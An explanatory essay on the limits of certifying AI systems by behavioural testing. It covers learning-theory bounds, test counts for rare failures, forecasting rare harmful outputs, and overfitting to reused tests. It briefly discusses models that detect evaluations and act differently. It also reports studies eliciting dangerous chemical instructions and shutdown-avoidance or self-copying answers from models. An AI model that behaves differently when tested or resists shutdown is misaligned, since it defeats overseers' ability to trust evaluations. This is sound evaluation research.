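# Can behavioural tests certify how an AI system generalises without interpretability?

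## What it means to certify how a system generalises

A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the system's actions and any reasoning it writes out, but not the computation that produces them. Machine learning has relied on such tests for decades, and statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones, gives them a rigorous basis. Safety assessors ask more of these tests, because they usually want to know that a system will behave as its designers intended in conditions that nobody tested. Researchers disagree about whether test results can support that claim without an understanding of how the system works inside.

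Suppose a company has built a coding agent, an AI system that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files to complete the tasks a user sets. The company has run the agent on 3,000 test tasks, and the agent never deleted a file without the user's authorisation. The company now plans to deploy it on a million tasks a day. What may the company claim, based on the tests, about how the agent will behave on those tasks?

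It can claim that the agent deleted nothing improperly in those 3,000 tasks, because that only reports what happened. It would like to claim that the agent does not delete files without authorisation. Most of the difficulty lies in inferring the second claim from the first, and assessing that inference requires some terminology.

### Risk, sampling and the parts of a certificate

*The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes the learning problem with three components. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor returns the right output y for each input. A learning machine must choose, from a given set of functions, the one that best approximates the supervisor's outputs. For the coding agent, the generator is whatever supplies the tasks, and the supervisor is the standard a judge uses to decide which deletions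 the user authorised.

A loss function L scores each answer. Here L is 1 if the agent makes an unauthorised deletion during a task and 0 if it does not. The risk of a system f is its expected loss over the distribution F of tasks:

R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) dF(x, y)

With a loss of 0 or 1, the risk is the probability that the agent fails on a task drawn from F. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows F. The company can compute the empirical risk, the average loss over its n test tasks, which is zero (0 failures in 3,000 tasks). Every statistical argument from a behavioural test is an inference from the empirical risk to the risk.

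That argument normally assumes that the test tasks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and one draw does not affect another. This assumption is easy to break without noticing. If the company wrote 30 tasks and then made a hundred variants of each, it has 3,000 results but much less evidence than 3,000 independent tasks would provide, because an agent that handles one variant of a task safely will probably handle the others safely too.

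The company draws test inputs from the test distribution, and the inputs in actual use come from the deployment distribution. The same agent can have very different risks under the two. Any difference between the distributions is called distribution shift.

A certificate is a justified claim that names a property, the conditions it covers, a maximum failure rate and a confidence level. "The agent is safe" is not a certificate because it specifies none of these. The company might instead certify, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes an unauthorised deletion in at most one in a thousand tasks drawn from the test distribution. Here, 95% confidence means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, the maximum it computed would be at or above the agent's true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. Supporting this claim would take about 3,000 independent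 test tasks with no unauthorised deletions. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would still mean about a thousand unauthorised deletions daily.

### Doing well on the test distribution and following the intended rule

In-distribution generalisation means performing well on new inputs from the same distribution as the test. Intended generalisation means following the rule the designers had in mind, including on inputs unlike those tested. A system can generalise perfectly in distribution and still not generalise as intended.

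Suppose an agent is given one file in each task. Its designers want it to delete the file if and only if the user has approved the deletion, but training has produced an agent that deletes the file if and only if it is in a temporary folder. In the test tasks, the user has approved the deletion exactly when the file is in a temporary folder, because the test writers thought only of users who want their temporary files cleared.

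| File | Share of test tasks | Intended rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, temporary folder | 50% | delete | delete |
| Not approved, other folder | 50% | keep | keep |
| Not approved, temporary folder | 0% | keep | delete |
| Approved, other folder | 0% | delete | keep |

The learned rule has zero risk under the test distribution. This is more than any finite test could establish, and three million further tasks from the same source would reveal no failures. But if 1% of the tasks in deployment involve a temporary file that the user wants to keep, the agent deletes 10,000 such files a day.

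The certificate stays true throughout, because it covered only tasks from the test distribution. The company would be mistaken if it read the certificate as a statement about use. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for the underlying situation, in which several models fit the training and test data but behave differently elsewhere.

### Why learning theorists settled for prediction

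The founders of learning theory deliberately gave up on recovering the true rule. In his lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik contrasts two goals. The goal of classical statistics is to identify the unknown function, while the goal of VC theory, which Vapnik developed with Alexey Chervonenkis, is to imitate it. Let f₀ be the true function and f the one chosen from data. Identification requires f itself to be within some tolerance ε of f₀. Imitation requires only that the risk R of f be close to that of f₀, so that R(f) − R(f₀) ≤ ε.

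For numerical predictions with squared error as the loss, the book of 1999 contains a short calculation that shows what the weaker goal leaves out. The risk splits into two terms:

R(f) = ∫ (f(x) − f₀(x))² dF(x) + ∫ (y − f₀(x))² dF(x, y)

The second term is noise in the data, which no choice of f can change. The first term is the squared gap between the learned function and the true function, weighted by how often each input occurs. An input that never occurs has zero weight, so a gap there adds nothing to this term, however large it is. The bottom two rows of the table are such inputs.

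Vapnik had practical reasons for accepting that loss. One is the curse of dimensionality. If approximating a function of one variable takes N terms, approximating an equally smooth function of d variables takes N to the power d, so ten terms in one dimension become ten billion in ten dimensions. Estimating those terms well takes even more observations. Another reason is that reconstructing a full probability density from data is in general an ill-posed problem, meaning that a tiny error in the data can produce a large error in the solution. Vapnik therefore advised anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step."

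One of the book's examples concerns two categories of objects, each normally distributed in n dimensions. A statistician who first reconstructs both distributions gets a curved boundary between them with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, which is 33,152 in 256 dimensions. A flat boundary needs about 256. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of classical statistics, recommended the flat boundary even where the true one is curved. Vapnik reports that in high dimensions the theoretically correct version seldom succeeds in practice, so a model known to be wrong can predict better than an attempt to estimate the right one.

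In the preface to *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data* (1982; Russian original 1979), Vapnik observed that limited data may be enough to estimate a function's values at a few given points even when it is not enough to estimate the whole function. A safety assessor who wants assurance about untested conditions moves closer to estimating the whole function, which Vapnik advised people with little data not to attempt.

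*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) states that if a set of candidate functions has a finite VC dimension, choosing the function with the fewest training errors leads, as data accumulate, to the lowest risk attainable within that set. A finite VC dimension means that there is a limit to how many points the functions can sort into two classes in every possible way. The result holds for any probability distribution, provided it does not change, and does not require anyone to guess the form of the true mechanism.

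Leo Breiman reached a similar position through consulting work. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) describes nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. He gives two goals for studying it, to predict future responses and to learn how nature links them to the inputs. Data modellers, whom he put at 98% of statisticians, assume a form for the mechanism, fit it, and check the fit. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on data it has not seen. Kass (2021) recalls that the computer scientists of the 1990s largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded.

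Two of Breiman's projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency illustrate the criterion. In one, his team tried to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, building the predictor on five years of data and testing it on the following two. The false alarm rate was too high, and Breiman counted the project a failure. In the other, the team had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. They had 30,000 compounds of known structure, set 5,000 aside at random, and built a decision tree from 1,500 yes–no questions. The tree was right 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Both projects used held-out tests, which are tests on data used neither to train nor to select the model, and both tests gave a clear result. But the chlorine test used a random split, so its test compounds were bound to resemble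 the training compounds, while the ozone predictor was tested on later years than those it was built on.

Breiman's criticism of data modellers bears directly on certification. He argued that their conclusions describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's, and that the usual checks of fit are too weak to tell good models from bad. In a simulated problem with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Two statisticians could therefore fit different models to the same data, pass every check, and reach different conclusions about the mechanism. Breiman took this as a reason to trust predictive accuracy instead, and held that an accurate algorithmic model could give more reliable information about nature than a data model could.

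Cherkassky goes further than Breiman did in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*. He argues that finite data can yield a good predictive model but cannot recover a true one, so the sound philosophical position is instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction and not descriptions of reality. That may be right for ozone, where we can learn about the mechanism in the atmosphere only through data. It applies poorly to the coding agent, where the black box is the trained model itself. The company has all of the model's parameters, so recovering its mechanism need not depend on a sample of its behaviour.

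In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so can generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

### White-box access and interpretability

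There are many options between behavioural testing and interpretability. White-box access means access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on a given input. Interpretability means methods that explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. These methods need white-box access, but a person can also use that access without explaining anything.

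Suppose a small network scores each file, and the agent deletes a file only when its score exceeds 3. Given the network's weights and the range of values each input may have, a program can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit can reach. If this shows that the final score must lie between −0.5 and 2, no input within those ranges can trigger a deletion. This proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody would have thought to test, without sampling or confidence levels. But it is a long list of inequalities, and reading it would teach someone nothing about which features of a file the network responds to.

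An explanation may also fall short of a certificate. A researcher who studied the agent in the table might find an internal signal that tracks temporary folders and show that it causes deletions. The company would then know which tasks to worry about, which is very useful, but it would still not know how often the agent fails. So whether behavioural tests can do without interpretability is a separate question from whether they can do without white-box access.

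### What the inference assumes

The company needs five premises to get from 3,000 clean results to a claim about a million tasks a day. Two of them, that there were enough tests and that nobody had fitted the system to the test, support a claim about the test distribution. The other three extend that claim to deployment. Similarity of conditions, one of those three, would be enough to extend it if the deployment distribution matched the test distribution exactly, including every detail a system could use to tell them apart, because no input would then arise on which a rival rule differed from the intended one. Real tests do not match use that closely, so the company has to defend the last two premises separately.

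1. The tests are numerous enough, and independent enough, for the failure rate that the company wants to claim.
2. Nobody has fitted the system to the test, whether by training on its tasks or by picking, out of many versions, the one that happened to pass.
3. Conditions in use are similar to those of the test, so that distribution shift does not carry the agent into kinds of task on which it fails.
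4. No rival rule fits the training and test data as well as the intended rule while departing from it on tasks that will come up in use.
5. The agent's behaviour does not depend on being tested. A model may be able to tell tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness whether or not the model acts on the difference; the premise fails if it does act on it.

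## What a held-out test proves and how many tests it takes

Mathematics can settle whether the company ran enough tests more completely than it can settle the other premises. Suppose for now that the company finished the agent before the test began, drew the 3,000 tasks independently from the test distribution, and judged every result correctly.

### The guarantee for a fixed model

If an agent fails a task drawn from the test distribution with probability p, it completes n independent tasks without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tasks, that probability is less than one in a trillion if the agent fails one task in 100, about 5% if it fails one in 1,000, and about 74% if it fails one in 10,000. A clean record on 3,000 tasks is therefore overwhelming evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but very weak evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

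To turn this into a bound, the company chooses an acceptable chance of error, δ, and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. With 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.0998%, or about the one in a thousand stated in the certificate described earlier. The perfect record is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 unauthorised deletions a day.

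The same reasoning works when the agent fails some tasks, with the binomial distribution describing the number of failures in n tasks. One failure raises the number of tasks needed to certify a failure rate of one in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,740, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. The company has to fix the number of tasks in advance. If it can keep extending a failed test until the agent passes, a bad agent will pass by luck more often than the stated 5%.

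Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is more general. It covers any loss between 0 and 1, such as a score for how much damage a deletion did. If R̂ is the average loss over n tests and R is the true risk, then

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof takes the total deviation of the losses from their mean, multiplies it by a positive number λ and exponentiates the result. Because the tests are independent, the expected value of that exponential splits into a product with one factor per test. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because each loss lies in an interval of length 1. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, then bounds the probability of a large deviation, and λ = 4ε makes the bound as small as possible. The factor of 2 covers deviations in both directions. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives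 the number of tests:

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Measuring a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 tests by this formula. With 3,000 tests the margin is about 2.5 percentage points, so a company that applied Hoeffding's inequality to its clean record could claim only that its failure rate is below 2.5%, a bound 25 times weaker than the exact one. Hoeffding's bound is weaker because it must also hold for failure rates near one half, where results vary most from sample to sample, and a record with no failures does not need that allowance. Halving the margin ε quadruples the number of tests, whereas halving the maximum failure rate certified by a clean record only doubles it.

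Both derivations use only the agent's losses, so the numbers would be the same whether the agent were a lookup table or a network with a trillion parameters. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) makes this point about held-out testing in general, which is valid as long as the samples are i.i.d., whatever the model's structure. This result, a theorem within its limits, is the best argument for certifying systems by their behaviour.

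Those limits matter because the guarantee is about average performance, and a model that does well on average may still always fail on a small set of inputs. Wu and colleagues also study Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that turn n input bits into an answer and so have 2ⁿ possible inputs. They prove that, for natural families of tasks, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries to reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one that is wrong on M inputs. With 40 input bits and 1,000 wrong inputs, that is about a billion queries. The result holds even when the number of queries exceeds the number of bits needed to write down the circuit. Finite testing can therefore support the claim that a model fails at most one time in 1,000, but showing that it never fails requires either near-exhaustive testing or some knowledge of the model's structure.

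### Why bounds on training are weaker

The bounds that Vapnik and Chervonenkis derived apply to a different situation, in which the same data both select the model and measure its error. A training procedure that searches through many functions may pick one because the sample happens to flatter it. A bound on its error must therefore hold for every function it could have picked. If there are N of them, adding up N separate chances of a misleading sample changes the formula to

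n = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²)

For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, N is 2 to the power of 16 billion. Guaranteeing that its training error is within one percentage point of its risk would take about 55 trillion examples, compared with 18,445 for a held-out test of one finished network. Many sets of functions are infinite, so VC theory counts the different ways the functions can label a sample. The VC dimension limits how fast that count grows with sample size.

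A large network can therefore have a useless error bound from its training data and an excellent one from a held-out test. This advantage depends on not using the test to select the model. If a company uses one test to choose among many versions of its agent, the test becomes part of training.

### The cost of certifying rare failures

| Maximum failure rate to certify | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
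|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

To certify that a system will average at most one failure over some period of use, a company has to test it on about three times as many tasks as that period will contain, without a single failure. For a limit of one unauthorised deletion a day, that means three days' worth of traffic, or 3 million tasks. An agent that meets the limit may well fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing all 3 million tasks without a failure. To have a 74% chance of passing, its true rate must be about one in ten million, a tenth of the rate the company is trying to certify.

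Aviation engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Under US civil aviation guidance, catastrophic failure conditions should occur fewer than 10⁻⁹ times per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets such a requirement. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no relevant knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the program has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. A 50% chance of surviving another billion hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

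Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether engineers could learn faster by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In data from tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, while total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 in the same units. The running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failure.

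Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just met it would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Waiting to see one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but such systems cost so much that testers could rarely run more than ten. They then tried extrapolating from the fall in failure rates as bugs were fixed, using error data from six programs. One program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

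Road vehicles need less reliability per hour, but demonstrating it could still take years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20% of its value, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries and crashes are more common, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million could be enough.

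*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The warning about small counts is fair, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact binomial formula. The figure of 8.8 billion miles does use a normal approximation, but the approximation works well for the 96 deaths expected over that distance.

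Testing a coding agent can take less time because a company can run thousands of copies at once, whereas aircraft software has to run in roughly real time and a car has to drive its miles. If a task takes ten minutes, 3 million tasks take 57 years of running time, but 10,000 copies would finish them in about two days. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in use, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate even the extreme reliability the paper considers in about 1.3 years. They added that judging whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. For the agent, the main difficulties are likely to be finding 3 million independent, realistic tasks and judging each result reliably.

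### What prior evidence can save

A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate p, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. If she has no information beforehand, she might treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, her probability that the next m will also be clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 3,000 tests and a day of a million tasks, that is 0.3%, so she should be 99.7% sure of at least one unauthorised deletion on the first day. Her 95% upper limit for p is again about 0.1%, so Bayesian statistics does not reduce the number of tests needed unless she has further evidence.

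Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer must be in a program before testing it. Suppose the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but engineers can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer who gives the program that 50% chance after a failure-free test must have given it a 45.8% chance beforehand. In another, she must have given it 49.9%. In both examples, nearly all of her confidence had to come from before the test.

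Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the coding agent never deletes a file improperly and that it does so once in 100,000 tasks. The 3,000 clean tasks raise her confidence that it never does so from 50% to 50.7%. If the alternative had been a failure rate of one in 100, the same tasks would have practically ruled it out. Clean tests can therefore rule out frequent failures, but they barely change her opinion about rare ones.

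A strong prior is legitimate if good evidence supports it. An earlier version of the agent may have completed millions of tasks without an unauthorised deletion. Those tasks would count in full if the new version were identical in every respect that affects deletions, but this is hard to show. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, or of how much a given difference should reduce confidence. A good record for the development method helps only modestly. If all ten earlier products met their targets, an assessor who began with no opinion of the method should still give the next product a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

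Combining several such sources helps, but in their view it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Understanding how a system works could in principle supply the missing prior, which is one reason the limits of sampling are relevant to the case for interpretability.

### Related tasks and grading errors

All these figures assume independent tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. The usual formula for the standard error, which estimates how far an average score may be from its true value, assumes that the questions are independent. Miller's correction takes every pair of questions in the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds these products to the variance. If a system tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products are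 mostly positive and the standard error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, those questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on a third test, RACE-H. Social scientists have used these corrections for decades, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for them, reports that language-model tests still lack a standard implementation.

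In the earlier case of 30 original tasks with a hundred variants each, the 95% upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 9.5% if the agent always treated the variants of one original alike. If the correlation between variants were only 0.1, the 3,000 tasks would give as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the bound would be about 1.1%.

When every task has the same score, every deviation from the average is zero, and so is Miller's correction. The company therefore cannot use its perfect record to estimate how strongly the variants are related. Unless it has other evidence, such as results from an earlier version that sometimes failed, the cautious choice is to count only the original tasks. Running the same tasks again helps little, because repetition averages out the randomness in the agent's responses to each task but does not reduce the uncertainty from having sampled only some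 of the possible tasks.

Grading also limits what a test can prove. In the framework of Wu and colleagues, the evaluator sees only a judge's verdict on each output, so a bound computed from verdicts covers only failures that the judge would recognise. If an automatic grader misses half of all unauthorised deletions at random, a bound of 0.1% on detected failures becomes 0.2% on actual ones. A systematic blind spot is worse because more testing doesn't reveal it. For example, a grader that searches the agent's commands for the word "delete" will miss cases where the agent overwrites files with empty ones.

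The company can measure how much the grader misses by planting failures for it to find. If the grader catches all of 60 planted deletions, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate, and the bound on the agent's failure rate rises only to about 0.105%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can have at least 90% confidence in both together, provided the planted deletions resemble the ones the agent would make. Checking a random sample of supposedly clean tasks by hand avoids that assumption, but it takes about 3,000 checks to rule out missed failures at a rate of one in 1,000. False alarms also add work. A grader that wrongly flags one clean task in 1,000 will produce about 3,000 alarms in 3 million tasks, and someone has to examine each of them before the company can call the record clean.

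### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass or a fail is a coarse measurement. An agent might complete two tasks without deleting anything, even though its chance of doing so was one in ten on the first and one in a billion on the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to predict failures from tests in which none occurred. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this for every test query and extrapolate from the queries with the highest values.

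The extrapolation converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many probability distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit such a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced −log p by a third. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase reduces −log p by a third of its remaining value, so the worst query in 10,000 would produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

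They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries per substance and four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, which implies that some of the others missed by several orders of magnitude. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in safety work, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

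Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses responses that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete responses per query and searched them for a keyword. The average error in the worst-query forecasts was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where that probability had stayed below one half throughout the test, the error was 0.14. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers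 to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

The coding company could apply the method by running each of its 3,000 tasks a hundred times and counting deletions, which would take 300,000 runs. It would need at least ten tasks with some deletions to fit the line. The result would be a forecast rather than a certificate, because the published method has no confidence level, and the paper lists uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the largest deployments in the paper were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

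*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states two assumptions on which the forecasts depend. The first is that the line stays nearly straight up to deployment scale. It curves for many common distributions, including the normal distribution. The normal distribution's upper tail falls away faster than a straight line, which makes the forecasts too high, while heavier tails make them too low. The second assumption is that the test includes the kinds of task that will have the highest scores in use. Suppose one task in 20,000 asks the agent to clean up a nearly full disk, and the agent often deletes the wrong files. A test of 3,000 tasks has only a 14% chance of including such a task, while a day of a million tasks will include about 50. The tasks come from the same distribution in both cases, but the line describes only those in the test. In the paper's plot for natural prompts, the highest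 deployment scores lay above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to 7,725 queries, using 30% for testing and 70% to represent deployment. It therefore extrapolates to a set only a little more than twice the size of the test set. The queries are a clustered sample because they consist of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals.

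Other researchers try to measure rare failures directly with fewer runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million failure might be split into six stages, where the model reaches each stage from the previous one about one time in ten. A tester can then estimate each step from a modest number of samples. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The score stays finite even when a method returns zero, as plain sampling usually does for rare events.

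In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses and periodically shift computing effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure being measured. They report that this gives more efficient and more reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. They use the model's internal representations to judge which responses are heading for failure, so the method requires white-box access but not interpretability.

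## How a test loses value when systems are fitted to it

The bound of one in 1,000 for the coding agent assumed that the company had finished the agent before the test began. But developers usually test a version, study the result, change something and test again, mostly on the same tasks because new ones are expensive. The guarantee weakens as they try more versions and learn more from each result.

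### Choosing among finished versions

Suppose the company builds k versions before testing any of them, runs them all on the same n tasks and keeps the one with the best score. Choosing the best score favours lucky versions, so the earlier formula for picking among N functions applies, with k in place of N. Solved for the margin of error, it is

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With 3,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.5 percentage points for one version, 4.2 for 1,000 versions and 5.4 for a million. The margin grows slowly because the number of versions, k, appears only inside a logarithm in the formula.

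The bound from a clean record weakens proportionally more. Suppose each of 1,000 versions makes an unauthorised deletion in one task in 500, and that different versions fail on unrelated tasks. Any one version has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, but there is a 91% chance that at least one will. If the company presents that version as if it were the only one, the usual formula gives a maximum failure rate of one in 1,000, half the true rate. The corrected bound is ln(k/δ)/n, or 0.33%. Certifying a maximum of one in 1,000 would take about 9,900 clean tasks instead of 3,000.

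An outside assessor may not know k. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few developers could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, report that Meta tried 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so picking the best of them inflates the score less than picking the best of as many independent models. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 such variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even before correcting for hidden variants.

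### Building a version from earlier scores

The logarithm disappears when developers use earlier scores to design the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with a contest in which the answers to n yes–no questions are secret and contestants see only their scores. A contestant can do well without reading a single question:

1. She fills in k answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all.
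2. She throws away every sheet that scored below one half.
3. For each question, she submits the majority answer among the remaining sheets.

With 3,000 questions, the sheets she keeps are right about 50.7% of the time on average, hardly better than chance. But when many sheets vote, their combined advantage grows in proportion to the number of sheets, while the random scatter in the vote grows only with the square root of that number. With k sheets and n questions, the final sheet's score therefore exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). With 1,000 coin-tossed sheets, it would score about 63% on the original questions but only 50% on new ones.

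The bound for fixed models still covers the 1,000 random sheets. It fails for the last sheet because the contestant built that sheet from the random sheets' scores, and different scores would have produced a different sheet. The number of final sheets she might have submitted grows exponentially with k, so a bound that covers all of them has a term proportional to k in place of the earlier formula's ln k.

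A test can lose value in this way without anyone cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables that are pure noise. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training data and, as a precaution, keeps only those that show the same correlation in the held-out data. She then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier and tests it on the same held-out data. It appears to be over 63% accurate, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data.

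The coding company's engineers usually learn far more from a test than the score. Suppose the first version of the agent fails 30 of the 3,000 tasks, and the engineers read those 30 transcripts and add an instruction to fix each failure. If the instructions are so specific that they help with nothing else, the agent will pass every task on the next run, but its true failure rate will still be about 1%, or 10,000 unauthorised deletions a day.

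### Two ways to reuse a test

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which lets the analyst query the test data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks how well a model performs, the algorithm compares its average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst could have computed that herself, so she learns only that the held-out average is close to it. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added. It stops answering queries after it has returned a fixed number of these held-out averages.

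The noise limits the influence of any single held-out example on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This prevents the analyst from tailoring a model to chance patterns in the sample. The number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 variables carried real information, she still found a good classifier.

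To guarantee answers within one percentage point of the truth for 1,000 questions, even with the smallest possible budget, the constants in the proof require about 170 million held-out examples. Testing a thousand models fixed in advance to the same accuracy would require about 53,000. Dwork and colleagues used only 10,000 in their simulations because they chose looser settings than the proof allows, with a threshold of four percentage points. An answer can therefore be wrong by about four percentage points, 40 times the failure rate the coding company wants to certify.

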